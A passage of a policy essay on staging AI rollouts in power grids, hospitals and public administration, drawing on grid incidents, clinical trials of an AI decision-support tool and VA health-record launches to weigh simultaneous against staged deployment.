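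### Planning for one loss at a time

Grid operators prepare for such shocks with the N−1 rule. With N elements in service, the grid must be able to lose any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station, and keep the rest within their limits. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW, bring 900 MW into a city. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each and the city keeps its power. If two fail together, the third would have to carry all 900 MW, and relays would soon disconnect it too. After a first loss, operators therefore rearrange the flows so the grid can survive another.

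N−1 planning works because separate elements rarely fail within the same half hour. Suppose 100 substations each have a controller that fails once in ten years, and operators need 30 minutes after a failure to prepare for the next one. If the controllers fail independently, a second failure will come within those 30 minutes about once in 180 years. If they all run the same AI model, and a tenth of each controller's failures come from a cause shared by all of them, all 100 will fail together about once a century. N−1 planning does not protect against this if it counts the controllers as 100 separate elements.

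Grid planners already often treat two lines on the same towers as one element, because one storm could bring down both. By the same logic, everything that one version of an AI controller can switch should count as one element. If a grid can withstand a sudden loss of 1,500 MW, no single version should be able to switch more than that, however many sites run it.

### Solar panels with the same setting

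A setting shared by many devices can endanger a grid even when no AI is involved, as Germany found with its small solar installations. Technical rules once required these installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which their inverters (the devices that convert the panels' current for the grid) did automatically. The rule was harmless while there were few panels, but by about 2011, installations with this setting could supply far more power on a sunny day than the 3,000 MW whose sudden loss the continental European grid was designed to withstand. If a modest surplus of power had pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz, the panels would have switched off together and turned the surplus into a severe shortage.

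Engineers recognised the danger before it caused a blackout. In 2012 the government ordered a retrofit of roughly 300,000 installations, which took several years. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises above 50.2 hertz. Technicians could set older ones that couldn't do this to switch off in groups, at different thresholds. An operator could protect a grid from identical AI controllers in a similar way, for instance by making each site wait a different random time before reacting. This would help when every site reacts the same way to a signal, but not when a model keeps giving every site the same wrong instruction.

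### Data centres that left together

On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line in Virginia from lightning failed. Automatic switches disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, as designed, which caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. In response, data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to backup power, removing that demand from the grid.

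The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the data centres' own protection systems had disconnected them. It traced most of the loss to systems that count voltage disturbances. At some data centres, three disturbances within a minute trigger a switch to backup power, and the site stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

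Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* put the number of data centres at 60, or an average of 25 MW each. Losing one of them would hardly affect the grid. Each site had protected its computers sensibly, but according to NERC, planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not the combined loss of so much demand. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that supports it.

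A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, described in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). A conductor came loose from a line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. This common cause led data centres using almost 3,000 MW to switch to backup power. The switch raised the grid voltage, which set off a cascade in which roughly another 1,100 MW of load disconnected about a minute later. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., put the total at about 3,800 MW, its largest event of this kind. The figures are preliminary. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

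Fixed rules, not AI control, caused both the German problem and the Virginia events, so these cases are only indirect evidence about AI controllers. An AI model would probably react less uniformly than a fixed threshold, but engineers would find it harder to predict when the model would react than to look up a threshold.

Both problems also built up gradually, as Germans installed solar panels over many years and companies connected data centres one by one. But nobody had to check the combined effect before more were connected, so the slow pace gave little protection.

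### Warnings that took years to become rules

NERC published its review in January 2025, and another 1,500 MW disconnected from the same part of the grid in February. In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest warning. The seven actions it set out for grid companies are not mandatory, and companies face no penalties for ignoring them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

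On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the commission wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. The draft standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW on lines of at least 100 kV (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, October 2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the commission in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

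The first standards will cover connection requirements and the data planners need to model these sites. They will not yet set a minimum for ride-through, the disturbances a site must tolerate without disconnecting. Wharton expects that minimum in 2027, three years after the first event. Bell (2026) reports in *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* that the Texas grid operator is already introducing mandatory ride-through rules.

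The industry had met this problem before with wind and solar inverters, which PJM notes also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM says it agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. That experience did not lead to timely rules for data centres. This record matters for any AI programme that relies on someone stopping at a failed gate, because grid engineers are unusually careful and still let the exposure grow. Negligence alone does not explain the delay. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that the data centres' trade group wants any rules to reflect what the equipment can do and not to single out one industry.

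### What control rooms use AI for

Grid operators have so far described using AI mainly for forecasts and office work. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas, predicts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from the next five minutes to a week ahead. ERCOT averages the results of seven kinds of model and adds another for some extreme weather, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Averaging reduces the errors peculiar to one model, but it helps less if all the models were trained on records that contain no storm similar to the one being forecast.

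ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the causes of faulty market prices. Most faulty prices came from wrong input data, and the existing checks could miss some problems for more than six months. Errors on a grid can therefore take as long to notice as errors in a tax office, even though an imbalance between supply and demand leaves only seconds to respond.

ERCOT's paper discusses language models only as a possibility. They might search manuals, summarise equipment records, or recommend emergency measures such as cutting off some customers. ERCOT considers them promising as support for experts, but objects that they have been trained on little specialised grid data, lack safety guardrails, do not account for physical laws and give answers that depend partly on chance. Security standards also restrict ERCOT's use of cloud services. This is inconvenient, but makes it harder for a supplier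 to replace the model in many control rooms at once.

Other operators have also been cautious. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of grid operators, describes assistants that answer questions about desk procedures and company policies, while research on automated decision support was still being defined. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes from PJM's experiments that AI's enormous potential will take time to realise.

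The US laboratory NREL has worked on eGridGPT, a language model for the electric grid. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a later talk from the same laboratory, now called NLR, stresses deferring to experts and being reluctant to oversimplify. Fluent summaries could undermine both if a tired operator reads them instead of the measurements. These accounts date from 2024 and 2025, and control rooms may have gone further with AI since.

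### From the test bench to the live grid

CISA and its partner agencies, which advise against letting language models make safety decisions, also describe how to introduce AI into industrial plants. They advise operators to begin on test equipment, where quick and crude trials are enough, and then move to more realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware connected to a simulation. The AI should enter live operation only after sufficient testing on those systems, and the agencies regard live operation as a further stage of testing.

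The agencies want operators to limit how far AI controls equipment in live operation without a person's involvement, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also advise setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems. For example, a grid company could decide to go back to its old demand forecast whenever the AI forecast has been more than 3% wrong for two hours. The company would need to keep the old forecast running so that it could switch back.

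The guidance also favours sending data out of the control network to the AI system rather than giving the system permanent access to the network. With this setup, the AI can advise operators but cannot operate switches. Even so, CISA and its partners warn that false alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes.

Idaho National Laboratory has turned similar advice into COGNITO, a five-step process for electricity companies. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, set out the steps:

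1. The company identifies a problem and rates how well it handles the task today.
2. It chooses an AI use from a catalogue that sorts uses by the seriousness of their consequences and the maturity of the technology.
3. It assesses its risks, data, money, staff, legal duties and goals.
4. It plans the system in detail and decides whether to build it, buy it or find a partner.
5. It selects safeguards in proportion to the consequences.

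After the risk assessment in step 3, the company can decide whether to continue. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool* also calls for baseline measurements, criteria for moving from a pilot to full use, and safeguards such as manual overrides. The company can use those criteria as gates if it writes them before the pilot.

COGNITO presents AI as an analytical assistant and recommends starting small, but it assesses one organisation at a time. Ten neighbouring companies could each complete the assessment carefully and install the same controller, and none would be responsible for adding up the megawatts that the controller could switch across all ten. The operator of the whole interconnected region, or the regulator, would have to do that.

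### Staging by authority instead of region

Starting in one region limits harm less in a grid than in a health service, because a failure there can also affect connected regions without the AI system. Wharton's charts show that when the Virginia data centres disconnected in 2026, the flow of surplus power to neighbouring networks rose by about 3,200 MW within 30 seconds. The first region therefore has to be small in megawatts and ideally a separate interconnection, as most of Texas is.

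Suppose a company wants AI to control batteries and flexible factories at 10,000 sites, each of which can switch 0.5 MW. The surrounding grid can withstand a sudden change of 1,500 MW.

| Form of rollout | Sites with AI | Power each may switch without approval | Largest joint mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites, full authority | 10,000 | 0.5 MW | 5,000 MW |
| First regions only, full authority | 3,000 | 0.5 MW | 1,500 MW |
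| All sites, limited authority | 10,000 | 0.15 MW | 1,500 MW |
| All sites, advice only | 10,000 | None | Depends on the people who approve |

Staging by region limits the size of a joint mistake only until the later regions join. After that, a joint mistake can again reach 5,000 MW, however well the earlier stages went. A limit on the AI's authority protects the grid for as long as it remains in force. Simple devices at each site could enforce that limit, as long as the AI supplier cannot change them in an update.

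In a control room, an assistant could start by searching manuals and later draft maintenance plans, which engineers have days to check for mistakes. It could then suggest switching actions in shadow mode, and later make suggestions to operators, who would have to approve them. Grids have an advantage over hospitals here because an ordinary program can calculate the flows that would result from a suggestion and check that the grid would still meet the N−1 rule before anyone carries it out. That program uses equations, so it is unlikely to make the same errors as the language model, though both could use the same wrong measurement.

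An operator who has 20 seconds to accept a suggestion during a storm can do little more than trust it or ignore it. Real-time advice therefore needs its own small-scale introduction, like any other increase in the AI's authority.

Even a careful first stage would probably miss some defects. A large mistake shows up in the grid's frequency within seconds. But the data centres' counters were harmless until a line failed and reconnected in a particular pattern, and a trial at one 25 MW site would have shown a loss too small to worry anyone. To find such defects, the operator has to multiply each site's reaction by the number of sites that will eventually react the same way, which it can do as soon as one site reacts.

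Running AI controllers alongside older ones introduces a risk of overcorrection. If an AI controller and an older one both respond to the same 500 MW shortage, they may add 1,000 MW between them and then both cut back. Operators would need to assign each correction to one controller and test the two together before connecting them to the live grid.

### Could simulation justify a simultaneous start?

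The weakest premise in the case for simultaneous rollout of AI that controls equipment is that operators could reverse the change or rely on reserves. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that large drops in demand and oscillations happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Switching the AI off afterwards would not restore power to a city that had already lost it. Reserves would not be enough either, because operators size them for the loss of one large element, not for a mistake by every controller.

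Returning to the old settings can also cause harm. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC cautions that large customers must reconnect at a controlled rate, since a sudden return of demand would upset the balance again. An emergency switch that reverted 10,000 sites in the same second could have the same effect.

The argument that waiting would sacrifice too much is not strong either. Jones and colleagues cite data from various industries in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments. That figure may not hold for grid companies, and faster detection of failing equipment could prevent real outages. But given that figure, a company has little reason to assume large benefits before measuring any in its own pilot. Unlike Sweden's drivers, grid sites also don't all need to change on the same day. Germany replaced its inverter settings over several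 years while the grid kept running.

Simulation is most useful for supporting the premise that tests cover full operation. A grid follows physical laws, so engineers can connect thousands of copies of a controller to a model of the network and test them against simulated storms, line failures and faulty updates. They can also make every copy fail at once. Health services have no comparably reliable model of how doctors and patients would react.

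The results still depend on what the grid model contains. SAN reports that NERC examined data centres with a total demand of about 33,000 MW and found that grid modelling tools could not predict how 77% of that demand would behave in a disturbance. A simulation made before July 2024 would not have predicted the Virginia event unless its builders had known about the counters. Better data from the new standards should close part of this gap, but new devices with hidden settings can widen it again.

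A simulation could show how large a joint mistake the grid can survive, which would help set the limit on each controller's authority. A company could then justify starting at all sites at once if the grid would survive every controller making the worst move within its limit at the same time. But even a very good simulation would not provide a way to reverse the rollout, and it could not show that a shared defect is unlikely enough to do without one.

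Tools without access to switches need less protection. If an assistant that searches manuals gives a wrong answer in every control room, the grid is unaffected until someone acts on that answer. Forecasts need an intermediate level of protection, because a company with only one control room must adopt a new forecast for its whole area at once. It can run the old and new forecasts side by side for a year and keep enough reserve to cover the larger of the two.

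## Hospitals: trials, go-live days and the duty to keep working without the system

A wrong recommendation in a hospital harms one patient at a time, and usually only if a doctor or nurse acts on it, whereas a wrong switching order in a power grid can affect every customer within seconds. Hospitals also record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare deaths, return visits and medication errors with and without an AI system. When one hospital is in difficulty, ambulances can take new patients to its neighbours. Medicine already has an accepted way to introduce something new, the clinical trial, in which some patients receive a treatment before anyone knows whether it works.

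### A rollout that is also an experiment

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the new system, but the sites start at different times, in an order that researchers draw by lot. An early example was the introduction of hepatitis B vaccine in the Gambia in the 1980s, which health workers extended area by area over several years. A trial of an AI assistant in 40 hospitals could use this schedule:

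| Hospitals | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10) | Old | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group B (10) | Old | Old | AI | AI | AI |
| Group C (10) | Old | Old | Old | AI | AI |
| Group D (10) | Old | Old | Old | Old | AI |

Researchers compare hospitals with and without the assistant in the same quarter, and each hospital with its own earlier results. Hussey and Hughes (2007) proposed a widely used model for this, in which the expected result of hospital i in quarter t is

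μ + α_i + β_t + θX_it

Here μ is the overall average, α_i is how much hospital i usually differs from it, and β_t is the effect of whatever changed at all hospitals in quarter t, such as a flu epidemic. X_it is 1 if hospital i has the assistant in that quarter and 0 if it doesn't, so θ is the assistant's effect.

The model includes β_t because quarters with AI come, on average, two quarters later in the schedule than quarters without it. If better training were reducing medication errors everywhere by 2 per 1,000 patients each quarter, a simple comparison would show 4 fewer errors per 1,000 patients in the quarters with AI, even if the assistant had no effect.

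Other distortions are harder to remove. The model assumes that the assistant has its full effect from the first day, but staff usually improve with practice. Kenny and colleagues (2022) showed that ignoring such changes can make a helpful treatment look harmful. If the supplier updates the assistant in quarter 3, the researchers may mistake the effect of the update for that of experience. If a failure at one hospital diverts ambulances to hospitals still waiting for the assistant, those hospitals will look worse than they are. In quarter 5 every hospital uses the assistant, so the researchers would have no comparison group for detecting slow harm unless the operator keeps a holdback group.

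A stepped-wedge schedule is also not necessarily a staged rollout, because the starting dates are set by lot in advance and researchers often analyse the results only at the end. If the results are to decide whether the rollout continues, the operator needs an independent committee that reviews them before each step and can stop that step from going ahead. It also needs to leave enough time between steps to collect the results, since counting deaths within 30 days, for example, takes 30 days.

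### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice tested a language model in everyday care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and no senior doctor at hand. In the first version of its tool, AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button to get feedback. Penda's staff checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

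The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the record automatically each time a clinician finishes an important part of it. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing. Penda made changes to address two problems found in testing: acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and early settings produced too many alerts about missing details of the patient's history.

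*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where about half the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewing doctors judged care from the written notes, so clinicians who wrote fuller notes may have looked better than they were. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model behind AI Consult.

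*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

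After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, they estimated about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because officers with and without the tool were unevenly spread across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. A reduction that large now looks unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

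The trial also showed how far clinicians followed good advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and about 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought clinicians were justified in following or departing from the advice in only 28%. In shadow mode, Penda would have seen that the advice was mostly sound, but not that clinicians often did not follow it fully.

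Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as one serious harm per 1,600 patients, and Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

During the trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. Staff corrected it quickly, after it had affected 45 visits. A similar error could take the tool away from clinicians who had come to rely on it.

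Both studies used GPT-4o. Penda designed the tool to make switching models easy, so Agweyu and colleagues treat their results as a benchmark for one point in time. They expect newer models to do better, but the clinics would have to test those too.

### AI that writes the notes

AI note-taking tools draft the medical record from the conversation between doctor and patient. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, researchers followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the novelty of the tool or from a quieter month.

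Randomised trials give better evidence. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes three. In one, at an academic medical centre, doctors spent about 9.5% less time on notes but had to correct clinically significant errors in the drafts. In a stepped-wedge trial, practitioners became less exhausted and less disengaged. In a crossover trial, where participants switch conditions partway through, two tools reduced burnout and time spent on notes.

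Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI tools or to their usual way of working. Workload fell significantly with both tools. But the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which describes this comparison, rates the overall evidence as limited because a few commercial products dominate it and another hospital could plausibly see no fall in burnout.

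These trials mainly measured how doctors felt and how long they spent writing. If a tool leaves an allergy out of a note, the harm may come a year later, when another doctor relies on that note. A hospital that stages the rollout of a note-taking tool therefore needs to have pharmacists or doctors check a sample of notes against recordings, as well as ask users whether they like the tool.

### Chat tools that went straight to clinical staff

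The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) piloted an AI note-taking tool with a way for staff to report errors and for managers to spot patterns in them. At the same time, it took a different approach by giving staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that could involve patient information, according to the department's inspector general (VA OIG, 2026). The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools* reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools.

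The VA inspector general's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned in January 2026 that the health service had no formal process for reporting, tracking and responding to safety problems with the chat tools. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reported that VA's AI leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and had compared the tools to a search engine. The inspector general rejected that comparison because a language model composes new text. VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them after discovering a defect.

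The inspector general identified a risk to patients but did not find that the tools had hurt anyone. Without reports of errors, though, VA had little basis for saying that no one had been hurt. VA accepted the recommendations and promised better monitoring. The case is unusually direct evidence because it involved general-purpose tools in working hospitals. A large health service carefully piloted the AI product that looked like a medical tool, while giving thousands of staff one that could do more without the same protection.

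### Changing the record system in a day

Hospitals have far more experience replacing electronic health records, the systems that hold prescriptions, test results and notes, than introducing general-purpose AI. A hospital usually goes live with a new records system on a single day, because having two incomplete medication lists for one patient would be dangerous.

In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena studied 17 US hospitals that went live with new electronic health record systems in 2011 and 2012. They compared outcomes for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, in the 90 days before and after the change, and did the same for 399 other hospitals in the same regions. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15% at the hospitals that changed systems, a difference that chance could explain. Compared with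 the other hospitals, they found no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents.

This is reassuring for a hospital that plans to go live on one day. But the study was too small to rule out a few additional deaths per 1,000 patients, and a 90-day average would dilute any harm confined to the first week. The study also provides little evidence about a whole country going live together, because hundreds of other hospitals were working normally around each of the 17.

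Over a longer period, *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) found slightly shorter stays and slightly lower 30-day mortality at hospitals that adopted electronic records. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of 40 publications, found that most research on replacing one electronic system with another comes from single hospitals that adopted technology early and had good research departments. Less well-equipped hospitals may find the change harder.

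VA's programme is the best-documented example of a rollout across a whole health system. Harris (2026) described it to Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020. VA paused the rollout in 2021 to fix problems there, then added four sites in 2022. In April 2023 it paused again because veterans and clinicians said the system still didn't meet expectations. Only one hospital, in North Chicago and shared with the military, went live during that pause.

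VA's inspector general counted 360 outages, severe slowdowns and malfunctions at the first five sites over 22 months, or about one every two days, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). MDedge's *VA Restarts EHR Rollout After Addressing Issues* cites an investigation by two newspapers that found the new system had "played a role" in more than 4,400 cases of patient harm and six deaths. That wording doesn't establish how many of these cases the old system would have prevented. Still, staging limited the worst period to five of VA's roughly 170 sites.

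Unlike Phoenix's managers, VA paused its rollout twice. But the four sites that went live after the first pause also ran into trouble, so VA had evidently restarted before solving enough of the problems.

VA restarted the rollout in April 2026 with four hospitals in Michigan. Groups in Ohio and Kentucky, then Indiana, then Cleveland and Alaska followed at intervals of about two months. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, a second testimony from November 2026, notes that these 13 launches took place within six months, while the first six were spread from October 2020 to March 2024. VA officials told GAO that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets. VA had paused the rollout in 2023 because users were dissatisfied, but a survey of user satisfaction was still incomplete after nine more sites had gone live. VA had also not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

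People disagree about whether the new pace is safe. VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, said in November that there had been no critical patient safety issues in the 2026 launches (MeriTalk, *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track*, 2026). The association of VA physicians and dentists wants VA to stop and commission independent safety reviews (Graham, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*, 2026).

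For the Alaska launch on 24 October, Lawrence put the accuracy of prescription transfers above 99.9%. Alaska News' *White House lists Alaska among five states with new VA health record* (2026) reported that 537 of more than 137,000 prescriptions did not transfer, a success rate of 99.6%. The figures may differ because Lawrence meant the accuracy of only the prescriptions that did arrive. Mental health staff also checked about 40 referrals on launch day and found four missing.

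Alaska VA Healthcare had prepared for a year to launch its new electronic health record. Some employees took 22 extra training sessions so that they could help colleagues (Shrader 2026, *Alaska VA Healthcare Joins Federal Electronic Health Record*). Patients were told to refill prescriptions early and to expect disruption from ten days before the launch until six days after it. All this preparation was for 720 users at six locations. VA could hardly have organised it at 170 sites for the same morning, even though every site could in principle connect to the new system that day.

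VA credits part of the faster pace to replacing local adaptations with one common system, according to MeriTalk's *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments* (2026). Standardisation makes one hospital's experience a better guide to the next, so VA learns more from each stage. But a defect in the common system will also reach more hospitals, which makes simultaneous failures more likely once the stages are complete.

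### Changing a medical AI after approval

In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That process is slow for AI that improves with new data, so since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

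FDA guidance for AI devices asks for three things in such a plan: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make; how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, including the results the new version must achieve; and an assessment of the changes' risks and benefits. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. It could commit to releasing the new version under the plan only if that version finds at least 95% of strokes on scans from the new machine and does no worse than before on scans from the old one.

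Under the plan, updates must meet written conditions that a regulator has read. The plan does not by itself stop a manufacturer from updating every hospital on the same night once the update passes the manufacturer's own tests, so a hospital group that wants the update to go to a small group first has to agree on that separately.

Such plans also suit narrow tools better than general-purpose ones. The FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that don't alter the intended use, and replacing one large language model with another hardly fits that description. The FDA also never reviews many assistants, because US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can check the basis of the advice themselves. Kenya's regulator similarly decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. For these tools, a hospital can still write the same three elements into its contract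 with the supplier.

### Working without the system

Hospitals already have downtime procedures for computer failures. Staff consult a read-only copy of recent records on separate machines, print lists of patients' current drugs, write orders on paper and enter everything into the system later. US rules on the security of health data require plans for backup, recovery and emergency operation.

An AI assistant can also fail by giving wrong advice while the records are fine. Switching to paper would be excessive in that case, so staff need to be able to turn off the assistant alone and keep using the electronic record. Penda could turn off the assistant for individual clinicians through their logins, and its control group worked without AI throughout the trial, much as they would in a long drill.

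Hospital staff must also have time to do the assistant's work when it is unavailable. Suppose a doctor reads an AI summary of each patient's history in two minutes, while the full record takes ten. Without the assistant, a shift with 20 patients needs another 160 minutes of reading. If the hospital has filled that time with more appointments, doctors will have to see fewer patients or read the records less thoroughly.

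When a hospital can no longer cope, it can ask ambulance services to take new patients elsewhere, which is known as diversion. But US law requires hospitals with emergency departments to examine anyone who arrives and to stabilise those in an emergency, so some care has to continue even if the computer systems fail.

Diversion shifts patients to other hospitals. After a ransomware attack disabled a San Diego hospital group's systems in May 2021, Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Compared with the weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals there rose by about 35% and total patient numbers by about 15%.

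A region can work out how many of its hospitals can close to ambulances at once. Suppose it has ten hospitals, each of which receives 40 ambulances a day and can handle 48. If one closes, the other nine receive about 44 each, which they can manage. If two close, the remaining eight receive 50 each, which is too many. The region is like a power grid that can survive one loss but not two. A health service that starts its rollout in ten hospitals should therefore choose one from each of ten such regions, so that even if all ten failed, each region would lose only one. Once every hospital has the assistant, diverting ambulances no longer protects patients from a defect that all the hospitals share, and patients depend on each hospital's ability to work without the assistant.

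### One day within a hospital, stages between hospitals

There is a good case for a simultaneous rollout within a single hospital when the change affects the shared record, because running two records side by side is dangerous and neighbouring hospitals provide reserve capacity. The results of Barnett and colleagues suggest that a prepared hospital can do this without a large rise in deaths. An assistant that only gives advice doesn't need a simultaneous rollout even within one hospital. Penda's clinicians worked with and without AI Consult in the same buildings, and reviewers found no serious harm from the tool.

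Most of the case for a simultaneous launch no longer holds when it covers all hospitals at once. No hospital could rely on a neighbouring one, and the people who help colleagues through the first week would be needed everywhere at the same time. A supplier can connect a thousand hospitals to a hosted model in an hour, but Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult had a larger effect after Penda began encouraging and training clinicians to use it. A launch without that support might bring only part of the benefit while exposing everyone to the risk.

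In a staged rollout, hospitals can measure medication errors within weeks, but the Kenyan figures suggest that a small first stage would not reveal effects on deaths. Enlarging the stage would help, but it would also expose more patients to the AI. A reasonable compromise is to use near misses and checked samples to decide on the early steps, while recording deaths and readmissions at every step, since a stepped-wedge design can combine the results.

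### The patients who wait

A staged trial withholds the tool from some patients, and if the tool works, some of them will be worse off without it. Doctors generally accept this as long as there is genuine uncertainty about which group is better off. Penda's two studies show how easily people could overestimate what they know. In the first, clinicians using AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, and a manager might have concluded that it was wrong to leave any clinician without it. The second, a randomised trial, did not establish that patients did better.

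Waiting could still do substantial harm. If half of Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits took place without the tool for 90 days, and the trial's estimate held for all 45,000 of them, the tool would have prevented about 225 treatment failures. At the ends of the plausible range, it would have prevented 585 or caused 45. Most of that range favours the tool, so a long delay would need a good reason, such as a real possibility of rare serious harm that the trial was too small to detect.

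Some patients often have to wait for a new system however the order of hospitals is chosen. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) plans 26 launches in 2027 because training and support limit the pace. Drawing the order by lot would produce better evidence without making patients wait longer overall.

When patients wait only so that researchers can complete the experiment, the committee overseeing the trial should be able to end the wait early if the benefit becomes clear. The committee in the Kenyan trial reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping because of harm, but the researchers set no formal rule for stopping because of success, reasoning that the tool only advised clinicians. For an assistant that might save lives, a hospital group should write rules for stopping in either case before the first patient enters the trial.

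## Public administration: errors that surface late and fall on people who must appeal

A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, whereas a hospital often learns within weeks that a treatment went wrong because the patient comes back. The claimant has to notice the mistake, know about the right to appeal, meet the deadline and pursue the case for months. People who are ill, short of money or unsure of the language are more likely to give up, and many of them need the benefit most. If the office pays too much, the recipient has no reason to complain, and the error may surface only when an official demands the money back years later.

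The state also has no competitor. A shop that treats customers badly loses sales, and its managers notice, but a person whom the pension office treats badly can't apply to another one. A wrongly refused claim also looks like a saving in the office's accounts.

Legal principle also requires public offices to apply the same rule to everyone, so a ministry that uses AI in only some offices has to justify the difference.

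### Is it fair to treat citizens differently during a rollout?

Courts have often let governments try a policy in one place first. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a US federal appeals court let New York test work programmes for welfare recipients in only some districts. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental laws and regulations with a limited purpose and duration.

British courts set a limit on staged rollout in a case about Universal Credit, a benefit that the government introduced area by area. Two severely disabled men moved into areas that already had it, and each lost roughly £180 a month in disability payments that he would have kept if he had moved within his old council area. The High Court ruled in 2018 that this was unlawful discrimination, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020. The government was free to introduce the benefit in stages, but it had not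 justified reducing these men's income because they moved to a different council area.

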